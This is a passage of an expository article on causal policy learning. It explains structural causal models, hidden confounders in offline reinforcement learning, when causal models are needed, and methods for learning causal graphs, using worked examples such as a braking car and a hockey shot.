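# Causal policy learning: using structural causal models to make learned policies safer and more reliable

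## What a structural causal model says about states and actions

Causal policy learning is a branch of machine learning for programs that choose actions, such as driving software, robot controllers and systems that recommend medical treatments. A policy is a rule that maps what the program observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Most methods learn a policy from statistical patterns in past experience, and some of those patterns hold only where the experience was gathered. Causal policy learning also uses a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations that describe the effects of each action and each feature of the surroundings. A policy built on these equations is meant to keep working when conditions change.

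The approach combines causal inference, which developed mainly in statistics and econometrics, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe the two fields as having developed with virtually no interaction. In the 2010s, researchers began to combine them by treating a learner's choices as interventions in a causal model. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) wrote whole decision problems as SCMs to learn from actions that nobody had taken.

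### A braking decision

A car is approaching a stationary obstacle on a road that may be wet, and its driving software must choose between hard and soft braking. The state, s, is the situation when the software chooses: whether the road is wet, how fast the car is going, and how far it is from the obstacle. The action, a, is hard or soft braking. The next state, s', includes whether the car stopped in time or hit the obstacle. A reward scores the step, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for jolting the passengers.

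Reinforcement learning usually treats such problems as a Markov decision process (MDP). In the version that Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give, an MDP consists of the possible states and actions, a distribution for the first state, a transition model P(s' | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action carry everything from the past that matters for what comes next. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

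r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the car has no sensor for water on the road, the software must act after observing only part of the state, and the problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP).

### The same decision as a set of equations

An SCM describes the braking decision in more detail than a transition model. It has four parts:

- the observed variables, such as road surface, speed, gap, braking and outcome;
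- the noise terms, which stand for everything that affects those variables from outside the model;
- one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and its noise term;
- a probability distribution over the noise terms.

To generate one case, draw the noise terms and solve the equations in order, from causes to effects. Many repetitions give the probability of any event the variables can describe. For one time step of the braking problem, the two equations that matter most are

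a = π(s, u_a)

s' = f(s, a, u)

where π is the policy. The term u_a covers whatever varies in the choice itself, and u covers whatever else affects the outcome, such as tyre tread or a patch of oil. Elementary mechanics gives a simple form for the second equation. With speed v, gap g and a deceleration b(a, w) that depends on the braking and on the surface w, the car stops short if

v² / (2 b(a, w)) + u ≤ g

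and collides otherwise.

The causal graph is the diagram of these equations, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Arrows run from surface, speed and gap to braking, because the driver or the software takes them into account, and from all four variables to the outcome. An arrow allows for a direct influence but doesn't guarantee one, since the equation may not depend on that variable. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out direct influence, so Bareinboim and colleagues place a diagram's assumptions in its missing arrows.

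Any MDP or POMDP can be written as a structural causal model. For example, if the transition model gives a collision probability p for some state and action, the equation can draw u uniformly from between 0 and 1 and have the car collide whenever u is below p. This reproduces the collision probability exactly. Buesing and colleagues prove the general case. Because this translation is always possible, it adds no knowledge by itself, and Deng and colleagues do not count it as causal reinforcement learning. The useful information comes from further assumptions about which variables enter which equation and which noise terms are independent of one another.

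### Interventions, and what they leave alone

An intervention replaces one or more equations from outside and leaves the rest unchanged. The simplest kind, such as do(a = hard), replaces π(s, u_a) with a constant. The road surface then has no influence on the braking, and the arrows into the action disappear from the graph. This is called a hard intervention, whatever value the constant takes. A soft intervention substitutes a new equation that keeps some of the old inputs. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) gives an example in which random choices partly replace an expert's own, with a strength σ between 0 and 1. The action still depends on the state, but the influence of the expert's unrecorded intent weakens as σ rises.

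Installing a new policy is a soft intervention on the action. Suppose a manufacturer replaces human drivers, who braked by some rule μ, with software that follows π. The first equation changes from a = μ(s, u_a) to a = π(s, u_a). The second, s' = f(s, a, u), stays the same, because a tyre's grip on wet asphalt does not depend on whether a person or software applies the brakes. The software brakes hard on different occasions, so the mix of outcomes will change, but braking hard in a given state will still have the same consequences. In terms of probabilities, two policies generally produce different distributions of s' given s, but the same distribution of s' given s and a (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

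The transition model of an ordinary MDP also doesn't depend on the policy. The SCM adds a separate equation for each variable, and this separation is the reason to hope for robustness. A distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training and those of use, can often be treated as an intervention that nobody chose. For example, a rainy season changes the equation for the road surface but not the one for braking, while worn brake pads do the reverse. A learner that keeps the equations separate can update only the one that changed.

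Deng and colleagues use scurvy as an example. Eating fruit raises a sailor's intake of vitamin C, which prevents the disease. If sailors start to eat more fruit, a model that follows the causal order needs a new estimate only for fruit consumption. A model that factors the same joint distribution in another order may need new estimates throughout. More generally, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in the data usually come from changes in a few mechanisms. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) applies this idea to a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction and visibility. A conventional planner cannot work out which mechanism has shifted, but a causal planner can represent the change as an intervention on a particular component and plan accordingly.

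All this is an assumption about the world, which the equations do not guarantee. A cloudburst may wet the road, obscure the camera's view and cool the brakes at once. Some shifts do not fit the scheme well. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, name changes to the set of variables and biases in which cases enter the data. Even a shift that does fit may be hard to identify. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe a fair coin that, after some tampering, lands heads three times in four. The tampering may have turned half of the tails into heads, or all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Either change would produce the same frequencies.

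### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of SCMs, sorted causal questions into three levels. The braking example includes a question from each level.

| Level | Braking question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Among recorded stops with hard braking, how often did the car collide? | P(collision given a = hard) |
| Doing | If the software brakes hard at the next obstacle, how likely is a collision? | P(collision given do(a = hard)) |
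| Imagining | The car braked hard and stopped short. Would it have collided had it braked softly? | P(collision under a = soft, given that a was hard and the car stopped short) |

The question about seeing concerns a subgroup of past cases, selected by what the driver happened to do. The question about doing concerns all the cases in which the software would brake hard, whatever a human driver would have done. The last question is a counterfactual about one recorded event. To answer it, we hold that event's noise terms fixed, so that the tyres and the patch of oil stay the same, and solve the equations again with the other action. A transition model has no noise term to hold fixed, so it cannot express this question.

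The causal hierarchy theorem, which Deng and colleagues summarise, states that data from one level almost never suffice to answer questions at a higher level without further assumptions. An MDP estimated from data therefore summarises only one level, and that level cannot be identified from its numbers alone. The same table could hold either the frequencies of outcomes that followed an action when somebody chose it or the frequencies that would follow if the learner set it.

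### Hidden confounders and identifiability

Seeing and doing give different probabilities for the outcome when something influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the log comes from human drivers who could see whether the road was wet and braked hard mostly when it was. Hard braking will then be associated with collisions in the log, even if it prevents some of them, because water led to both the hard braking and the longer stopping distance. If the log doesn't record the road surface, the surface is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome. In the equations, u_a and u then share a component, and the graph conventionally shows this as a double-headed arrow between the action and the outcome.

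The error can reverse the ranking of two actions. In an artificial clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Older patients rarely recover, and treatment 0 is slightly better at every age where the choice makes a difference. If the size of its advantage is 0.1, the recorded recovery rate is zero under treatment 0 and 37.5% under treatment 1. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%, and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure 30%. A learner that has no data on age and chooses by the recorded rates therefore picks the worse treatment.

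A second example from the same work shows the effect on a transition model. A shop's stock is either full or empty, and each day a manager orders or does not. In this contrived example, a handling error occurs on nine days in ten. It reverses the manager's decision and also disturbs the next day's stock and the profit. In the log, an empty shop with no order is full the next day with probability 0.1. If a controller enforces "no order" in an empty shop, the probability is 0.82. The equation for stock is the same in both cases. The probabilities differ because a logged "no order" in an empty shop means that no error occurred that day, while the controller's decision gives no information about errors, which continue at their usual rate.

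This limits the invariance described above. The equation f stays the same when the policy changes, and so does P(s' | s, a), provided both policies choose actions independently of the hidden noise. A frequency table taken from the log of a confounded behaviour policy (the policy, human or machine, that chose the recorded actions) may not hold under the learner's own policy. In the shop, the loss is large, since the manager makes an average profit of 0.1 a day, worth 1 at a discount factor of 0.9, while the best ordering rule based on the stock level makes 0.82 a day, worth 8.2.

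More data from the same log would not show whether a better rule exists. In the log, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock and order. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second set of equations that gives the same averages, but in which profit is pure noise, unaffected by ordering, so every rule earns 0.1. Under the original equations, a better rule multiplies profit eightfold.

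A quantity is identifiable if it can be computed from the available data and the assumed causal graph. In the shop example, the effect of an order on profit is not identifiable. In the braking example, whether the effect of hard braking is identifiable depends on what the log records. If the log includes the road surface, and nothing else influences both braking and the outcome, averaging over wet and dry roads (back-door adjustment) gives the effect.

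### Where the data come from

In online learning, the learner acts in the environment and observes the results. Its own equation sets the action, so whatever influenced the human drivers no longer affects the braking, and the data can be used to estimate the effects of actions. However, the learner must try bad actions to find out that they are bad, which on a real road means collisions.

Offline learning uses only a fixed record of past behaviour. The record shows which outcomes followed which actions, but a learner needs an assumption to infer from it what an action would cause. The usual assumption, "no unmeasured confounder", is that nothing unrecorded influences both action and outcome. Under this assumption, P(y | do(a)) equals P(y | a) within each recorded state. "Off-policy" learning is a broader term that covers any learning from actions that another policy chose, even if the learner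 also continues to collect its own data.

In imitation learning, the data consist of an expert's observations and actions, and the learner tries to reproduce the expert's behaviour without knowing the rewards. Hidden confounders matter here too, since the expert may have reacted to something the learner cannot observe. The learner may also rely on features that accompany the expert's actions but do not cause them, a problem called causal confusion. Demonstrations from several settings can help to distinguish these features from the actual causes. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) treats the settings as different interventions on one SCM and assumes that none of them changes the direct causes of the expert's action. This assumption would fail, for example, with demonstrations from a dry region and a rainy one if drivers brake according to the state of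 the road.

### Three meanings of safety and reliability

Papers on causal policy learning often promise policies that are safer or more reliable, and the words cover at least three different things.

One goal is fewer violations of a safety limit, which is a stated ceiling on the probability or expected amount of a named harmful outcome. For the car, the limit might be that the probability of a collision under policy π must not exceed ε. The model has to include the harm as its own variable. If a collision is only a negative reward, a policy can cause more collisions and still raise its average return by making journeys faster.

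Another sense is smaller losses under distribution shift. Richens and Everitt measure these losses by regret, the shortfall in expected utility against the best policy for the conditions in question. The drop in performance between training and new conditions can be misleading, because a wet road makes even the best policy perform worse. A careful policy may do much worse in winter than in summer and still have little regret. This sense is the closest to the argument from invariant equations. It also seems to be what da Costa Cunha and colleagues (2025) have in mind in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* when they list "reliable generalization" among the obstacles to practical use.

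The remaining sense of reliability is less variation between training runs. The network's starting values and the actions the learner tries depend partly on chance, so the same algorithm can produce a good policy with one random seed and a poor one with another. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures this variation in two ways. The interquartile range gives the spread of the middle half of the runs, and conditional value at risk gives the average result among the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. The paper also applies both measures to fluctuations within a single training run and to repeated trials of one finished policy. In its tests on simulated control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

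Making a policy more reliable in one sense may not make it more reliable in another. Ten training runs may all produce the same policy, and that policy may still skid on a wet road. The definition of an SCM does not imply that training will vary less, because the equations describe the road and the random seed is part of the learning algorithm. But variation between runs affects how far any reported gain can be trusted. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward and different seeds gave values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the effect under study. The differences between runs were larger than those between the two rewards being compared, so a single run of each could have favoured either.

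## Deciding whether a policy needs a causal model

Building a structural causal model takes expert time and adds assumptions that may be wrong, so a developer should first find out whether the policy needs one. That depends largely on whether whoever chose the recorded actions saw anything that the learner will not see. In the braking example, human drivers saw the wet road, but the log did not include it. If the software had gathered the data by driving the car itself, the road surface could have influenced its braking only through its sensor readings, which it can record.

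Schulte and Poupart (2024) formalize this argument in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*. They conclude that in most standard settings, the conditional probabilities that reinforcement learning ordinarily estimates already measure the effects of actions. The exception is offline learning about a policy other than the behaviour policy when part of the state is hidden from the learner. The preprint's test is whether the learner and the behaviour policy have the same observations. The test in the journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), is whether the learner could execute the behaviour policy. The learner may then see more than the behaviour policy did, as long as it sees everything that policy used.

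### Why observing the causes of an action is enough

The result rests on a short lemma. Let A be the action, Y any outcomes, and X a set of other variables that includes every direct cause of A. Then

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

In other words, doing and seeing give the same answer.

To see why they agree, we can write the joint probability of all the variables as a product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The intervention removes the factor for the action, P(a | direct causes of A), and leaves the others alone. Fixing X at x also fixes the direct causes of A, so this factor is a single number. A conditional probability is a ratio of two sums over the joint distribution, and the number multiplies every term in both sums, so it cancels and removing it changes nothing. Schulte and Poupart put this more simply in slides for *When Should Reinforcement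 Learning Use Causal Reasoning*: once we know both the action and its causes, cutting the arrows between them makes no difference.

If X omits a direct cause of the action, the factor can differ between cases with the same x, and it no longer cancels. The action then carries information about the missing cause, which distorts the estimate only if that cause also affects the outcome. For example, many online learners take a random action with a small probability ε and follow their current policy the rest of the time. X can safely omit the random draw because it influences nothing besides the action.

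The factor must also be greater than zero. If the behaviour policy never took action a in circumstances x, the log has no cases from which to estimate the right side. A log without hidden confounders can therefore still contain no information about the action the learner wants to assess.

### A hockey player's shot

Schulte and Poupart illustrate the lemma with a simplified hockey game. Three independent conditions each hold with probability 1/2: the player is healthy, the player is close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. The player scores if and only if they shoot, they are healthy and close to the goal, and the goalie is not healthy.

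An athlete who learns from experience knows their own health. When they are healthy and close, they score on half their shots, since only the goalie's condition is uncertain. If they are ordered to shoot in the same circumstances, they also score half the time, as the lemma requires.

A coach knows where the players are but not whether they are healthy. The coach sees half of all close shots go in, but only healthy players take these shots. If the coach orders every close player to shoot, half of the shooters will be unhealthy and unable to score, so the probability of a goal will fall to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

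The slides illustrate this with a story about the coach of the Vancouver Canucks. The Edmonton Oilers shoot only when healthy, and they score on half of their close shots. The coach sees how often they score but not whether they are healthy, and he tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. They score on only a quarter of these shots, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse than the Oilers.

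Suppose the coach sees a close player hold back and asks what would have happened if the player had taken the shot. In this model, a close player holds back only when unhealthy, so the probability of a goal would have been 0. The probability of a goal is therefore different for a shot the coach watches, a shot the coach orders and a shot the player declined to take, even though the coach sees a player in the same position each time.

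The error also affects the estimated value of a policy. Schulte and Poupart add the rule that a shot ends the attack, while a close player who does not shoot has a 1/2 chance of keeping the team in possession near the goal. Suppose the coach tells close players to shoot at random half the time. Let V be the expected number of goals from an attack that has reached the goal area. With the scoring rate for watched shots,

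V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, which gives V = 1/3.

With the rate for ordered shots,

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, which gives V = 1/6.

The coach would expect twice as many goals as the policy produces. Shooting at once is better than waiting under either calculation, so in this game the confounding makes the forecast wrong without changing which action looks best. It would change which action looks best if the team had another play that scored one time in three. The coach would rank that play below a shot, which seems to score half the time, even though the play scores more often than an ordered shot.

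Access to the players' medical records would help only partly. With health on record, back-door adjustment averages over healthy and unhealthy players, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4. But the zero comes from the assumed scoring rule. The coach could not have estimated it from the data, because no unhealthy player in the log took a shot.

### When online learning meets the condition

Schulte and Poupart argue that an online learner has access to the causes of its actions because it chooses those actions itself. The argument also covers off-policy algorithms that store experience from earlier versions of the learner's policy, because all the versions act on the same observations. It extends to offline learning if the learner and whoever generated the data both observe the complete state. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo first trained on games between Go masters, and both the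 program and the masters could see the whole board.

In practice, the condition can fail for several reasons, one of which is memory. Suppose driving software brakes early because it passed a sign warning of a slippery road. If the learner estimates the effect of braking from the current camera image alone, the sign becomes a hidden confounder, even though the software itself chose to brake. Schulte and Poupart avoid this problem by also conditioning the probabilities on the agent's beliefs, which summarise its past observations. A developer has to do the same in the learning algorithm, because access to the causes of an action doesn't help if the estimate ignores them.

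Old data can cause problems if an earlier version of the car had a sensor that the current one lacks. A safety driver who takes over when the road looks dangerous can also cause problems, because some of the recorded actions are then the driver's. Even in Go, a master may choose an opening because a particular opponent defends badly against it. That weakness affects both the move and the result but isn't visible on the board.

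Another objection is that an agent may not know why it is inclined to act. Elias Bareinboim uses the example of a gambler whose drunkenness affects their choices. He suggests that the agent treat its own intention as evidence, so that the urge to make a risky bet becomes a reason to reconsider. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, and therefore the causes of its outputs. This is convincing for a program that acts alone and logs its inputs, but less so for a system that shares control with a person. Even for the gambler, randomly assigned bets would give correct average effects, though they would not capture the extra information in the gambler's intention.

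### The case that causal knowledge is indispensable

Bareinboim and colleagues argue more broadly that every standard reinforcement learning problem implicitly encodes an SCM, because any environment in which an agent acts consists of mechanisms that an SCM describes. For instance, calling a problem an MDP amounts to choosing a family of SCMs that share a causal graph.

Bareinboim and colleagues define a learning task by whether the learner sees or sets the actions, what it may assume about the environment's structure, which policies it may choose from, and what reward it seeks. Their central argument builds on the point that one cannot tell from a table of transitions and rewards whether the learner set the actions or only watched them. The Markov property can hold in both cases, so checking it does not distinguish them, and the best policy can differ between them. They therefore call causal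 knowledge "indispensable".

Conversely, knowing what one's own actions do is not enough to predict another agent's log, which makes it harder for agents to pool their experience. In the shop example of the previous section, a learner could find out by experiment how stock and profit respond to its orders. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second shop that responds to those orders in the same way but produces different records when its manager is in charge.

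A log can also be confounded for one candidate policy but not for another. In another of their examples, a physician treating alcohol-dependent patients first chooses behavioural therapy or medication based on the patient's condition, then decides two months later, based on the response, whether to intensify the treatment. The "no unmeasured confounder" assumption holds if the new policy uses the same information, but fails if it prescribes a fixed sequence to everyone, because the policy's inputs then no longer include what the physician acted on. That information is still in the log, so the analyst can adjust for it. A developer should therefore list the behaviour policy's inputs, the log's contents and the inputs the new policy will have in use.

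The case for explicit causal models is strongest for tasks beyond ordinary online and offline learning. Examples from Bareinboim and colleagues include learning first from a possibly confounded log and then by experiment, deciding whether to intervene and on which variables, and imitating an expert whose rewards are unknown. A transition model with one designated action cannot represent an intervention on a different variable, so it cannot help choose which variable to intervene on.

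The two sides disagree less about ordinary online learning than their language suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues list it as a task that needs no structural assumptions, and in the simplest case their learner averages the rewards that follow each action. They count knowing that the learner set the actions as causal knowledge, and Schulte and Poupart's argument relies on the same fact. In practice, every project needs to document who chose the actions, but only some need a causal graph of forty variables.

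Schulte and Poupart also accept that causal models have uses in online learning. A graph can identify variables the learner can safely ignore, and answering questions in hindsight requires an SCM. For example, if a player passes and the team scores a moment later, the goalie must have been unhealthy, so a shot by a healthy, close player would certainly have gone in, even though the ordinary conditional probability of a goal is still 1/2. The slides express some doubt about the value of such answers, since nobody knows the outcome when making the decision, but mention that the answers could supply additional training data.

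### What robustness to change requires

The lemma applies to the environment that produced the data. An online learner that has driven only in summer may estimate the effects of braking correctly and still have no estimate for braking on ice. Richens and Everitt prove a stronger requirement for agents that must cope with many such changes. An agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. As the regret approaches zero, the model approaches the true one.

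Here, an agent has "learned" a causal model if someone could work out the causal graph and its probabilities knowing only the agent's utility function and the policy it adopts under each shift.

In a version of the braking example, suppose a car has no sensor for water, and the harms of a collision and a jolt make hard braking the better choice whenever the probability of a wet road exceeds 0.4. A tester informs the software that a sprinkler will wet the road with probability q and otherwise leave it as it is. If the road is naturally wet with probability p, the total probability of a wet road is q + (1 − q)p. The tester raises q and finds that the software switches to hard braking at q = 0.25. Then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4, so p = 0.2. The software has never reported this probability, but an optimal policy has to reflect it. The tester can also recover the arrows of the graph by combining interventions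 on different variables.

The theorem has strong assumptions. The shifts must include interventions on all the relevant variables and random mixtures of them, and the agent must be able to adapt its policy to each shift. The best policy must differ between shifts, since otherwise an agent could ignore the changes. The decision must also affect utility only directly, not by changing other variables that utility depends on. A single braking decision can meet this condition if we treat the collision as part of the utility, but a whole journey cannot, because braking now changes the speed and the gap at the next decision. The theorem therefore does not apply to most reinforcement learning problems.

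*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses sequential decisions. The agent receives goals, such as reaching one state and then another, in an environment it fully observes. If it achieves multi-step goals at close to the best possible rate, its policy determines the environment's transition probabilities to within an error that shrinks as the goals get longer. A tester can estimate one of these probabilities by having the agent choose between two goals, for example that an action succeeds at most k times in n attempts or that it succeeds more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice indicates how likely success is. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain a model of these probabilities.

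This time the tester recovers an ordinary transition model for the agent's own actions. The model has no separate equations for road surface, speed and braking, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if one of these mechanisms changed. An agent therefore needs less causal knowledge to be competent at many goals in one environment than to be robust to changes in that environment.

### Whether an implicit model is enough

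The theorems imply that robust agents must learn a causal model, but they give only limited support to training for robustness instead of writing a model down. Both theorems assume an agent that already performs well, and neither guarantees that a training method will produce one. The 2024 theorem also implies that, within its assumptions, an agent that has not learned the causal structure will have high regret under some shift. A larger network does not remove this problem when the data are confounded. If it were trained on the human drivers' log without the road surface, it would reproduce the misleading link between hard braking and collisions.

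Training a policy without an explicit causal model is most plausible when the learner sets its own actions in a wide range of conditions, for instance in a simulator that varies friction, visibility and brake wear independently. The training data then contain many of the interventions that reveal the causal structure. An explicit causal graph might add little to such a learner's performance, and could reduce it if the graph wrongly omitted an arrow.

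Even then, engineers can inspect an explicit model and dispute its assumptions before the car is on the road. To extract an implicit model, they have to query the policy under many shifts, and the result is reliable only if the policy already has low regret under those shifts, which is usually what they are trying to establish. An implicit model may also leave out harms that matter, because the 2024 theorem covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. If the reward ignores injuries to cyclists, the agent can meet the theorem's conditions without representing what causes them, but a safety limit on those injuries needs a variable for them.

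### A decision table

A project may fit more than one row. For example, a car that learns online in summer and will also drive in winter fits both the first and last rows, and needs what the last row requires.

| Situation | Do the recorded probabilities give the effects of actions? | Is a causal model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Yes, if the estimates take account of everything the policy used, including memory | Not to estimate effects, though a graph may reduce the data needed |
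| Offline learning with the same observations as the behaviour policy | Yes, for actions that the behaviour policy sometimes took in the same circumstances | Not to estimate effects |
| Offline learning with fewer observations | Not in general | Yes. If the log contains the missing causes, adjust for them; if not, add assumptions or run experiments |
| Hindsight questions about a recorded case | No, even in online learning | Yes, an SCM with noise terms |
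| Expected distribution shift | Only for the conditions of training | Yes, for the mechanisms likely to change, either written down or learned from sufficiently varied interventions |

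## Building the graph of states and actions

A developer building a causal model for a policy first has to work out which variables affect which. This usually takes five steps: choose the variables, use the order of events to rule out arrows, add known physics and expert knowledge, learn the remaining arrows from data, and check the result by intervening. The first three steps need little or no data and can remove most candidate arrows.

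### Variables, time order and known physics

For the braking car, the variables might be the road surface, the speed, the gap to the obstacle and the braking, which the car records many times a second. Each state variable appears twice in the graph, once for the current time step and once for the next. Effects can't come before their causes, so no arrow runs backwards in time. If the steps are also so short that the state variables don't affect one another within a step, the only arrows left to find run from the current state and action to the next state. But if a step lasts a full second, braking lowers the speed and the lower speed changes the gap within the same step, so the graph needs an arrow straight from braking to the gap.

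Time order also fixes the direction of each arrow, which is often impossible to determine from observation alone. For example, if A determines B and B determines C, and both rules are reversible, the same data would also fit a chain from C to A. Luczkow (2020), in *Structural Causal Models for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independences between variables and so cannot be distinguished using passively collected data. A graph over time with no arrows inside a time step avoids this ambiguity because every arrow must point forward in time.

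Requiring arrows to run forward in time greatly reduces the number of possible graphs. In a standard test problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, using four state variables and one action. Counting the next values of the state variables, the graph has nine nodes, which allow about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ graphs without cycles. If arrows can only run from the current state variables and the action to the next state variables, there are 20 candidate arrows, and the developer can examine them one at a time.

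Known physics can settle some of these arrows without data. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a wheeled robot whose forward speed affects both of its position coordinates, while its turning rate affects only its heading. In the car example, braking does not change the weather. Because leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, an expert who is unsure should include the arrow and use data to decide whether to remove it.

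### A test for one arrow

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proves that one statistical test is enough to decide whether each remaining arrow belongs in the graph. The proof assumes that the recorded variables make up the whole state, that each variable depends on its own previous value, that no arrows run within a time step, and that the next values of different variables are independent given the current state and action. It also assumes faithfulness, meaning that no influences cancel so exactly that a real effect doesn't show up in the data.

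Under these assumptions, an arrow runs from the action to a variable if the action still helps to predict that variable's next value once the whole current state is known. For an arrow between two state variables, the test takes account of the action and all the other current variables. Conditional mutual information measures how much the prediction improves:

I(A; S′ⱼ | S) = E[ log₂ ( P(s′ⱼ | s, a) / P(s′ⱼ | s) ) ]

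Here S′ⱼ is the next value of variable j, and E is the average over the data. The result is in bits and is zero when the action adds no information.

The following invented log covers 200 braking manoeuvres by human drivers, who braked hard mostly on wet roads. For simplicity, each manoeuvre counts as one time step.

| Road before | Braking | Cases | Road wet afterwards | Car stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
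| Dry | Soft | 80 | 8 | 80 |
| Dry | Hard | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Wet | Soft | 20 | 18 | 5 |
| Wet | Hard | 80 | 72 | 60 |

The graph needs no arrow from braking to the road surface. Among roads that were dry before the stop, 10% were wet afterwards whether the braking was hard or soft, and among roads that were wet before, 90% were wet afterwards in both cases. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore always 1, and the information is zero. Overall, the road was wet after 74 of the 100 hard stops and only 26 of the 100 soft ones, but this difference disappears when we compare roads that started in the same state.

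Whether the car stopped short is a different matter. On dry roads it always did, so braking contributes nothing there. On wet roads it stopped short in 65% of all cases, 75% of hard stops and 25% of soft ones. The information on wet roads is

0.8 × [0.75 log₂(0.75/0.65) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.35)] + 0.2 × [0.25 log₂(0.25/0.65) + 0.75 log₂(0.75/0.35)] ≈ 0.12 bits

Half of the cases were on wet roads, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

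Estimates from real data are rarely exactly zero even when there is no effect, so the developer must set a threshold and keep only the arrows whose estimates exceed it. A threshold of 0.01 bits keeps the arrow from braking to stopping. But if only one road in a hundred were wet, the average would fall to 0.0012 bits and the test would delete the arrow, even though braking matters just as much on a wet road as before.

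### Masks trained with a transition model

A table like this is impossible with dozens of continuous variables, so Wang and colleagues estimate the two probabilities with neural networks. Their 2022 method, Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL), has served as a baseline for later work. It trains one network for each variable it has to predict, whereas a direct approach would train one for every pair of variables.

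Each network converts every input, including the action, into a list of numbers called features. It then takes the largest value of each feature across the inputs and uses these maximums to predict the variable's next value. To leave an input out, CDL sets its features to minus infinity so they are never the largest. CDL trains the networks to predict accurately under three masks: one that keeps all inputs, one that omits a single input chosen at random, and one that keeps only the causes found so far. It estimates each input's conditional mutual information as the average difference in log-probability between predictions with and without that input, and removes inputs below the threshold from the final model.

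Another way to get a sparse model is to penalise the network for each input it uses. Wang and colleagues criticise this approach because a large penalty worsens predictions of rare events, while a small one leaves spurious links. CDL has no such penalty, but its threshold creates a similar difficulty, as the case of the rare wet road shows.

CDL was tested in two simulated environments, one with chemical reactions of varying causal complexity and one with a robot handling objects on a table. In some of the complex environments, the accuracy of dense models, which use every input for every prediction, fell by 60–90% in states unlike those seen in training, while CDL's accuracy stayed about the same.

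### Experiments chosen by the agent

Instead of analysing whatever data it happens to have, an agent can choose actions that reveal the graph. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Doing*, apply this idea to a communication network in which one fault sets off alarms on other devices. An action treats one type of alarm on one device, which they model as an intervention on that variable. The treatment can affect alarms further down the causal chain but not those further up. The algorithm repeats four steps:

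1. **Act.** Ignore alarms that are not sounding. Among the rest, use the current graph to find the K most likely root causes, and let the policy choose only among these.
2. **Orient.** For each pair of alarms i and j, take the cases in which the agent treated i. Compare what happened to j with a model's prediction of what would have happened without the treatment. If the average difference is not zero, i is a direct or indirect cause of j.
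3. **Prune.** Score the graph by how well it predicts the data, minus a penalty for each arrow. Delete any arrow whose removal raises the score.
4. **Learn.** Update the policy from the stored experience.

Cai and colleagues prove that this procedure can identify the graph if the causal order is correct, the data are plentiful, faithfulness holds and there are no hidden confounders. They also give a bound on the loss from using the wrong graph:

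V(true graph) − V(learned graph) ≤ R_max / (1 − γ)² × (D + B)

V is the expected return of the policy trained with each graph, R_max is the largest reward, D is the number of actions that only one of the two graphs allows, and B is the number that both allow. D + B is at least 1, so the bound does not shrink to zero even when the learned graph is perfect. At γ = 0.9 the bound is at least 100 R_max, but if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most 20 R_max. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee, at least at that discount factor.

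Cai and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm, which gave 900 possible actions. They first estimated a graph from 2,000 passive observations and scored it by F1, which combines the share of claimed arrows that are real with the share of real arrows found. This graph scored 0.64 and missed almost half of the real arrows. After the agent had experimented, the score rose to 0.84. When the agent started from a random graph instead, the score reached about 0.7 after only 20 episodes and eventually 0.84. Each of three standard learning algorithms cleared the alarms in fewer steps with the causal mask than without it, on average over four random seeds.

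It is unclear how much of that last gain came from causal knowledge. The mask removes both alarms that are not sounding and alarms that are only symptoms, and a simple filter could remove the first kind without a graph. A comparison with such a filter would separate the two effects. The method also requires an action for every state variable, which suits a repair system better than a car, whose software cannot control variables such as whether the road is wet.

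Luczkow's more basic objection is that an action chosen in response to the state is not a strict intervention, because the arrow from state to action remains. Schulte and Poupart's lemma implies that this causes no error if the analysis accounts for everything the policy observed.

### Arrows that exist only in some states

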